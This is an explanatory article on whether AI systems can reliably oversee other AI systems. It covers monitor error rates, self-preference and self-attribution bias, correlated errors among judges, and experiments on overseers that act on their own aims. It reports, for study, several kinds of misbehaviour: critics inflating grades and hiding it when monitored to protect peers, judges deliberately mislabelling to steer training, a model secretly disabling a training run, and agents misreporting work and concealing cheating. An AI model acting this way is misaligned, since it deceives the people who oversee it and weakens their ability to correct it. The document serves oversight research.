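# Whether AI overseers can be trusted to oversee other AI systems

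## What an AI overseer does and why its reliability is in question

AI systems now write software, run experiments and carry out long tasks on computers, and companies increasingly use other AI systems to check the results. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves, usually with the help of other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, which treats human ability as limited, as well as human time.

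When one AI system oversees another, there are three roles. The actor is the AI system that does the work. The overseer is the AI system that checks the work (papers also call it a monitor, judge, auditor, guard or verifier). The principal is the person or organisation both should be working for. If someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug and a second model reviews the fix, that person is the principal, the agent is the actor and the second model is the overseer.

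### Why people cannot check everything

Time is the more immediate shortage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that shipped about a million lines without writing any by hand. Team members may review pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) but do not have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing.

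The use of AI to oversee AI has spread beyond AI companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Asking a person to approve each step gives limited protection, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.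 Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where none of their own files were at risk. A careful developer would probably do better than 13.6%, but these conditions less easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

Some work is too hard to review reliably, even with unlimited time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding what a collection of experimental results implies about a model's safety. Bodkin and colleagues, however, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand.

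### One case: a coding agent and the model that approves its actions

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the original default, it asks the user for approval before doing either. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, gives or refuses approval instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works.

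In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The system lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project folder, since version control records those edits. Shell commands, including the deletion command, go to the classifier, as do web requests and changes outside the folder.

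The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the output of tools, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions there. Without that output, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

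The classifier decides whether to allow or block each action. In a fast first pass, it answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, the model examines the same input again, reasoning step by step. Allowed commands run. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user. The branch deletion would fail this check because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

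So a refused action can eventually reach a person, but an approved one goes ahead without human review. OpenAI's counterpart for its Codex agent works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713, including any dangerous ones it missed, and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

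### Three uses of a verdict, and what an error costs in each

Auto mode uses the overseer's verdict to decide whether to allow an action. A violation that gets through does immediate and sometimes permanent damage. A false alarm means the agent has to try once more, but users who tire of repeated interruptions can switch to a mode without this check.

Where an overseer comments on code and leaves the decision to a person, the trade-off is explicit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want OpenAI's code reviewer to raise the findings that maximise this quantity:

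P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a wrong comment wastes another 15. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes on average. With a 20% chance, the result is 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer does better to stay silent. A comment saves time on average only if its chance of being right is above one in three.

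A verdict can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, the overseer's judgement becomes the score. A missed fault then not only gets through but also earns the actor a reward. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a system is optimised for approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those the reviewer is least likely to catch. False alarms cause problems too. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator may learn overly cautious or stylised habits to pass its checker. They still accept an over-sensitive checker in training, but they accept more misses in the reviewer they ship to developers, who would stop using it if it raised too many false alarms.

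An overseer's third use is to provide evidence about whether a system is safe to deploy. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes overseers auditing models before release, as well as monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A false alarm in an audit delays the release of a sound system, while a miss can put into use a misaligned one, meaning one whose aims differ from its principal's. In most fields, later experience exposes mistaken results, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks such safe feedback because the first sign of an error may be the harm itself.

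### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

An overseer's miss rate is the share of violations it lets pass, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable work it flags. Anthropic measured auto mode's miss rate at 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and its false-alarm rate at 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible. Now suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in a thousand is a violation. There are 100 violations, of which the overseer catches 83 and misses 17. There are also 99,900 acceptable actions, and 0.4% of them is about 400. The overseer has therefore raised some 483 alarms, and about five in every six are false. In general, with v for the share of actions that are violations, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

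share of alarms that are true = v(1 − m) / [v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f]

If violations are ten times rarer, only about 2% of alarms are true, even though the overseer is no worse. The people who read the alarms will be tempted to stop reading them. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer's worth, because an overseer that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time in the first example.

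The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The choice of test cases matters even more. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, describes a stress test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. The summary's figures imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, because they were kinds of action the system allows without review. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70%.

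### Four reasons for the same miss

Suppose the classifier had approved the branch deletion. Afterwards there would be a recorded approval and missing branches, and at least four different failures would leave the same evidence.

The overseer may have been unable to see the fault. Perhaps the branches belonged to colleagues, and the only sign of this was in tool output that the system had removed. Or perhaps the model was not capable enough to work out what the command would do. The remedy is better information, better tools or a stronger model. Trębacz and colleagues found that a code reviewer that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

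The overseer may instead have been biased, meaning that its judgement errs systematically in one direction, whether or not it has an aim in doing so. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something resembling the user's approval for approval of that particular action. If it consistently errs this way, more information may not help and can do harm. The classifier performed worse on these cases when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the tool output. The remedy for a biased overseer is to remove whatever triggers the bias, correct for it, or get a second opinion from a model that does not share it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's own code-review process is a Claude model. It reports that, in the blogger's logs, a different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes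 that Claude had passed. This is suggestive, but the count does not show whether Claude has a particular weakness or whether any second review would have found those bugs.

The overseer may also have had no incentive to check. Checking takes effort or computation, and when violations are rare, approval is nearly always the correct verdict. A training process that rewarded an overseer for matching the usual verdict would teach it to approve. Using a stronger or less biased model doesn't solve this. The overseer's rewards have to depend on whether it catches violations, which in practice may mean planting known ones for it to find.

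Finally, the overseer may recognise a violation and let it pass because the outcome serves a goal that the principal does not share. Greater capability and better information help an overseer that fails to notice violations, but they backfire here because they help the overseer choose which violations to let through. The principal has to limit how much depends on the verdict, or check it in ways the overseer cannot anticipate.

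Experiments can separate some of these causes. If the overseer catches the fault when given extra context, it was probably blind to the fault before. If its verdict changes when it isn't told who wrote the work, it was biased. The last two causes are harder to tell apart, because an idle overseer and a disloyal one may both perform well when they expect to be checked. A disaster does not require disloyalty, however. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set sabotage aside and argue that honest, undetected errors are enough to produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

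### Who checks the checker?

To apply any of these remedies, someone has to find out how well the overseer performs, which makes them an overseer too. In the stress test of auto mode, another Claude model judged which of the classifier's decisions were mistakes, and people verified its judgements. Without that human check, the same question of reliability would apply to the model doing the judging. This is an old problem in the study of institutions, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture to the question of who will guard the guardians.

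With AI systems, the regress can also run forward in time. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents supplies the evidence that the next is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar chain, in which each model that passes inspection then inspects a stronger one. The paper models the chain as succeeding only if every step succeeds.

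One way to stop the regress is to trust some overseer's character. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe does this at the start by requiring that the first agent not be scheming. If people can establish this while the agent is still weak enough for them to examine properly, they have a foundation to build on. A first agent that is scheming can undermine the research meant to keep its successors safe.

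The alternative is to make the overseer's work useful whatever its motives. The principal can reward it for confirmed catches, compare its reports with those of other overseers, restrict what it can approve alone, or plant faults for it to find. People then have to verify something much narrower than the overseer's character, such as whether it reported a planted fault. However, a planted fault tests very little if the overseer can tell it from a real one, and comparing two overseers fails if they make the same mistakes or cooperate with each other.

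## Overseers that favour their own work or other AI systems

Two biases can affect a model's review of code it wrote. Self-preference is a tendency for a model to rate its own output above output that is as good or better, even when no label identifies the author. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate an action more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's own. Researchers measure self-preference by changing whose text the model reviews, and self-attribution bias by keeping the text the same and changing where it appears in the conversation.

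### Self-preference

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) measured self-preference with multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Five models answered the questions and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, without labels showing which was which. The researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed. Self-preference is harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one, so they needed to measure how often this happened.

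The stronger models overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but the true figure was 66%. Weaker models underrated themselves. One explanation is that strong judges recognise their own writing. Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge identifying an answer as its own and preferring it, in cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong one.

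There is a duller explanation. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and will also be bad at marking other answers to it. Its votes for its own wrong answer may be little better than guesses. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer over a better one. They then swapped in an equally wrong answer from another model and recorded the probability again. The question is just as hard the second time, but the judge has nothing of its own to favour. Self-preference is whatever difference remains:

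excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On the same kind of reading questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was a poor judge but did not favour its own answers. It voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 30%, which looks like a serious bias in isolation, but it voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 36%. The difference was −6.5 points, so if anything it was slightly biased against its own answers. Across 9 datasets and 16 models, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

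In some of the larger models, however, part of the effect remained after the control. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no excess, but the excess was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. Without the control, the figure fell with size, from about 50% for the smallest model to 22% for the largest, because larger models make fewer bad judgements of every kind. With the control, the problem is smaller overall but seems to grow with capability, which matters because developers want capable judges. These models are all small or old by current standards, so the trend needs checking on newer ones.

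### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate actions under three framings:

- In the baseline, the user pastes the action into a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn framing, the action appears as something the model produced earlier in the conversation, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn framing, the user asks the model to produce the action and rate it in a single response.

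The researchers used four main settings. For code correctness, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software issues and rated them from 0 to 10, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. For code security, the researchers inserted unsafe instructions into the code as comments that appeared to come from its maintainers. They kept the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. The third setting had 200 computer-use scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails and the rest a mix of malware pop-ups, fake technical support and genuine notifications. In the fourth, an assistant that handled company email was threatened with replacement and could leak confidential documents to outsiders.

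The paper names eleven models, though it gives the total as ten. All are from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Every model showed the bias in at least some settings.

For code correctness, the researchers report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn framing and 0.89 in the same-turn framing. The model therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly when it saw the patches afresh, and about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch straight after writing it. The drop came mostly from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

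The security results were worse. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering made no consistent difference.

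Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues tried baseline prompts that named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author, and a given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these prompts. The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

### Why tests on other systems' work miss this bias

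Developers usually test a monitor by collecting a fixed set of actions from other models or from people, labelling them and counting how many bad ones the monitor catches. Self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges something it has just produced, so a fixed set often doesn't trigger it.

Khullar and colleagues show this with patches that GPT-5 wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated them, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two framings that presented the patches as its own. GPT-5's AUROC on the same patches was 0.89 and 0.92 in those framings. On its own, this gap could reflect a difference between the two models, because the comparison changes the judge as well as whether the judge wrote the patches. But the researchers repeated the comparison for many pairs of models, and in the coding tasks the inflated ratings clustered where the judge and author were the same model.

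Suppose a team tests its monitor on 100 faulty patches from other systems and finds that blocking everything rated below 6 stops 95 of them, including 30 rated 4 or 5. In use, the monitor reviews its own patches and rates the faulty ones two points higher. Patches like those 30 would now pass, so the monitor would miss 35% of faulty patches instead of the 5% the team measured.

A test built on a fixed set of items can even show the opposite bias. On open-ended ethical questions with fixed texts, seven of ten models were on average stricter when the conversation presented the text as their own. In the computer-use scenarios, however, the bias appeared even though all the actions came from outside the model. So a fixed test may catch the bias, but finding none is weak evidence about how a model reviews its own work.

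In the baseline condition, a new conversation with no hint of authorship, GPT-5 gave its own patches about the same ratings as Claude Sonnet 4 gave them. The comparison across pairs of models also showed little systematic leniency by models towards their own code. Nearly all of the leniency in this task therefore came from the way the conversation presented the patch. This fits with the small excess of self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found in most models, although a preference between two answers might not show up when a judge rates one patch at a time.

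### What the remedies fix and what they leave

Developers can remove most of the self-attribution bias by asking the model to rate an action in a new conversation instead of the one that produced it. This is the baseline condition, which had an AUROC of 0.99. Claude Code's auto mode already works roughly this way. Using a new conversation takes some extra computation, since a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse work the model has already done. It also doesn't give the model understanding it lacks, so a model that wrote a bug because it misread the task may misread the task again.

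When the work is long, a reviewer needs to see more than the code change itself, so developers start a separate instance of the model and let it read the project, including whatever the first instance wrote about its own progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this goes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly been running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large tasks whose results are hard to check.

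By his account, the models regularly oversold their work and skipped the harder parts without saying so. One ran a setup script that failed with visible errors and reported that the job was finished. Another built a dataset in which the questions gave away part of the answer, and showed him a tidy sample without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it named the flaw immediately. A model also had to merge several approaches to a problem, one of which was plainly cheating. It had recognised the cheating but mentioned it only when he asked.

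Using a separate reviewer helped, and Greenblatt says it gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases if it is instructed not to trust existing write-ups. But the review was sometimes much more lenient when the working model wrote the reviewer's instructions. Reviewers sometimes believed a task was complete because of a write-up, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. They missed far more when nobody had told them what to look for. Their scores could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better while achieving less.

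These are one user's impressions, without counts, from work that he says is unlike typical use. He also estimated about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similar work. But his impressions show a weakness that the experiments on single patches could not. A fresh reviewer is no longer independent of the actor once it reads the actor's account of the work. The person running the review should write the reviewer's instructions, and should provide the code and results before the actor's summary, or instead of it.

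Using a different model as the reviewer removes self-preference in the strict sense and, as Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches suggest, most of the self-attribution bias. Some favouritism may remain. Khullar and colleagues cite research which found that models also prefer the output of similar systems, so a reviewer from another developer is a better remedy than one from the same family. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, but that is a separate problem from favouritism.

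To make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, Mahbub and Feng had a third model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and became more accurate when their own answer was wrong. The change hardly affected judges comparing two other models' answers, so the improvement isn't simply a result of the edits making the text worse. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar effect.

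Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences of style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers read like its own. Self-preference went back up. Without style to go on, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, usually the one it had given before. They call this "shared belief". Rewording cannot remove it, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct. Shared belief may also explain part of the excess that Roytburg and colleagues found, because their control swaps in another model's mistake, which the judge may have no reason to believe.

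### Overseers that protect other AI systems

The problems described so far could occur even if the overseer had no interest in the outcome. A harder case is an overseer that identifies the right verdict but gives a different one because of what would happen to the system it is judging.

Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley reported this in 2026 and called it "peer preservation". *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, describes their design. A "critic" agent has to evaluate a second agent, its peer, or manage the server that holds the peer's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An honest evaluation leads to the peer's shutdown. The critic learns about its past dealings with the peer from a company file or a memory summary, and in some runs also from its instructions. The history comes with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for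 a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

The original study put eight models through six scenarios. In one, the critic summarises a year of the peer's losses and must grade the peer from A to C. The company's guidelines call for a C, which would lead to the peer's shutdown. In another, the critic can edit a settings file that controls whether the shutdown happens. In a third, it is told to move only files updated since 2025 off a server that is about to close, and the peer's weights date from 2024. A fourth compares how the critic behaves when it believes people are monitoring it and when it believes they aren't. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the peer.

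The replication ran five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. Critics tilted their evaluations in favour of their peers, including peers they had reason to distrust, and did so more for good peers than for bad ones. This confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, their results also differed from the original rates.

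More reasoning raised the rates for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered them for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rates for the four kinds of misconduct totalled 16.3% after the first stage of post-training and 15.1% at the end. But copying the peer's weights to another server fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, and pretending to comply while monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is only one small model, but a developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

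The models might protect their peers because they are playing a part. An old colleague on a doomed server is a familiar kind of story, and the model may be continuing it. If so, the behaviour should be weaker in less dramatic, more realistic settings, which the replication did not test. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their peers more. One explanation given in the replication is that smaller models are worse at noticing a test. If so, the larger models may have behaved better partly because they noticed the setup was artificial, which would make their low rates weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

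The models might instead be imitating the human loyalty found throughout their training data. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a commentary on the original study, raises this possibility and another, that training against causing harm has spread to the "harm" of deleting an agent. The replication gives both ideas some support. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, kept the history the same, and found no significant difference in how far the critics went to protect the peer. Loyalty would explain why good peers get more protection, and harm avoidance would explain why bad peers get some too and why Claude models sometimes openly refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical.

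Alternatively, the models might really be trying to keep other AI systems running. The human comparison is evidence against a special solidarity among AI systems, but the models could still have a broader aim of protecting whoever is under threat. At least one critic, Kimi K2.5, does not seem to have acted out of ignorance. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict with its instructions and included a justification for going ahead. The concealment also suggests more than biased judgement, since a simple bias would not disappear when someone is watching. But a person covering for a friend would also hide it, so a model imitating such a person would do the same.

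### Changing only what the verdict leads to

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which kept the evidence fixed and changed the consequence of the verdict. It used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an order to help either with experiments meant to distress AI systems or with running a political surveillance system. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

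The researchers told each judge that it was a classifier in its own developer's training pipeline. In the standard version, they added that transcripts labelled non-compliant would serve as negative examples, which would train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled compliant would serve as the negative examples. A third version left out any consequence of the labels. Each judge made 90 calls per version.

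Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed version. Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 85.6% of the time in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. The transcripts were identical in all three versions, so a fondness for Claude's style or sympathy with the refusal would have affected all three equally. The 71-point gap for Opus 4.8 must therefore come from the consequences the judge expected its label to have. Some judges showed this in their reasoning, where they acknowledged the refusal, objected to training it away and chose the false label.

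The judges' mistakes in the version without a consequence look more like ordinary error. The judges tended to reinterpret the question and count a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" ruled out that reading. It cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7% even in the standard version, but 75.6% of its answers then contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the same definition.

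Lynch and colleagues also returned to the looser definition and gave the judges an official option to decline. Most Claude judges usually declined, which is honest and gives the developer something to follow up. Opus 4.8 still returned the wrong label in 16.7% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%, although declining would have been enough to avoid taking part in the training. These errors nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the consequence.

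The same thing happened in a longer task, in which an auditing agent ran a whole simulated test of another model and then labelled it. With the standard consequence, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs ended in a wrong label.

Judges from other developers did much better on the original task, giving wrong labels in 1.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 14.4% (Kimi K2.6) of calls. These results don't show that these judges are safe, because the researchers chose transcripts about things Claude models tend to care about and did not look as hard for topics that might influence the other models. In 11 of 20 runs of a different scenario in the same report, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training run it objected to.

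The judges' behaviour is also not quite loyalty to another AI system. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned future versions of itself, but much of the judges' objection was to surveillance or cruelty, and many people would agree with them. The judges were still misaligned by this report's definition, because the principal asked for an accurate label and they used the label to influence training.

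### Telling a biased overseer from a misaligned one

An overseer is biased if its verdict changes with the style of the text or the text's place in the conversation while the consequences of the verdict stay the same. If the verdict changes with its consequences while the text stays the same, the overseer is pursuing an aim. The most useful test is therefore to vary either what the overseer is shown or the consequences of its verdict, and hold the other fixed.

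By this standard, self-attribution bias looks like a real bias. An overseer that wanted to protect its own work would respond to being told whose work it was, but Khullar and colleagues found that telling it made little difference. The mislabelling by Claude judges does not count as a bias by this standard. Peer preservation is harder to classify. The replication varied the critic's history with the peer and whether the peer was human, but a low score harmed the peer in every case. The informative comparison would keep the friendly history and make the score harmless. If the critic still inflated the grade, it would have a bias towards peers it likes. If it graded honestly, then it had inflated its earlier grades to prevent the shutdown.

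It also helps to give the overseer a way to decline and to check whether it turns to another method when the first is blocked. Its written reasoning is weaker evidence, since models don't always write down what drives their answers. An overseer and an actor could deliberately cooperate against their principal, but a pattern of leniency alone is little evidence of this. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model with no such intention can produce the same approvals, so ruling out deliberate cooperation doesn't establish that the overseer works.

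In these tests, a verdict that changes with its consequences is strong evidence that the overseer has an aim. But an unchanged verdict is only weak evidence that it has none, because an overseer that suspects a test has a reason to behave. Lynch and colleagues mention related work that put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. Its rate of blackmail rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

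## Errors that overseers share, and judgements swayed by expectation

A second overseer is useful only if it catches violations the first one misses. Suppose two overseers check every action, either can block it, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first let through, so 1% of violations get past both. If they always miss the same violations, 10% still get past both.

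Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m be the miss rate of each overseer and r the correlation between their errors. When r is 0, a miss by one tells you nothing about the other, and when r is 1 they miss exactly the same violations. Then:

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² is the chance that two independent overseers both miss, and the rest is the extra overlap that the correlation creates. For m = 0.1:

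| Error correlation r | Violations that both miss | Share of the first overseer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

For a larger panel, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With an average correlation of 0.4, no number of extra judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

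### How far language models share errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

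The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would be fewer than one if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

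Some items are harder than others, which would make any group of judges err on the same ones. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and it explained at most about a third of the shortfall. The answer key may explain some of the rest. Many of these items are open to more than one reading, so models that share a defensible minority reading are counted as sharing an error.

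Other panels give broadly similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models choosing between two responses were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and about 2.9 on a set of safety comparisons. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for e-commerce data with 21 judge configurations, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. But that panel outperformed each of its members, so Kohli's finding that a panel barely beats its best judge doesn't hold everywhere.

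*SynthAVE* also reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If those figures applied to two monitors that each miss 10% of violations, both would miss 5.8% of violations if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Choosing a reviewer from another family is worth doing, but it removes only about a third of the overlap.

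The amount of overlap also depends on the task and the pair of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event catches every forecaster out, but the paper cites a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

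Whether two models come from different developers is a poor guide to whether they make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Anyone who wants a second overseer for its independence has to measure how often it makes the same errors as the first, preferably on the kinds of violation it will face. None of these studies measured monitors that watch agents, so their correlations only roughly indicate how often two monitors would miss the same violation. Shared errors also weaken peer prediction, which scores an overseer by comparing its reports with those of others.

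### Whether the overlap grows with capability

Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so a raw agreement rate says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

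The chance figure is how often two independent models with those accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer when available.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice tests and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues separately reached the same conclusion. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for whether the two models came from the same company.

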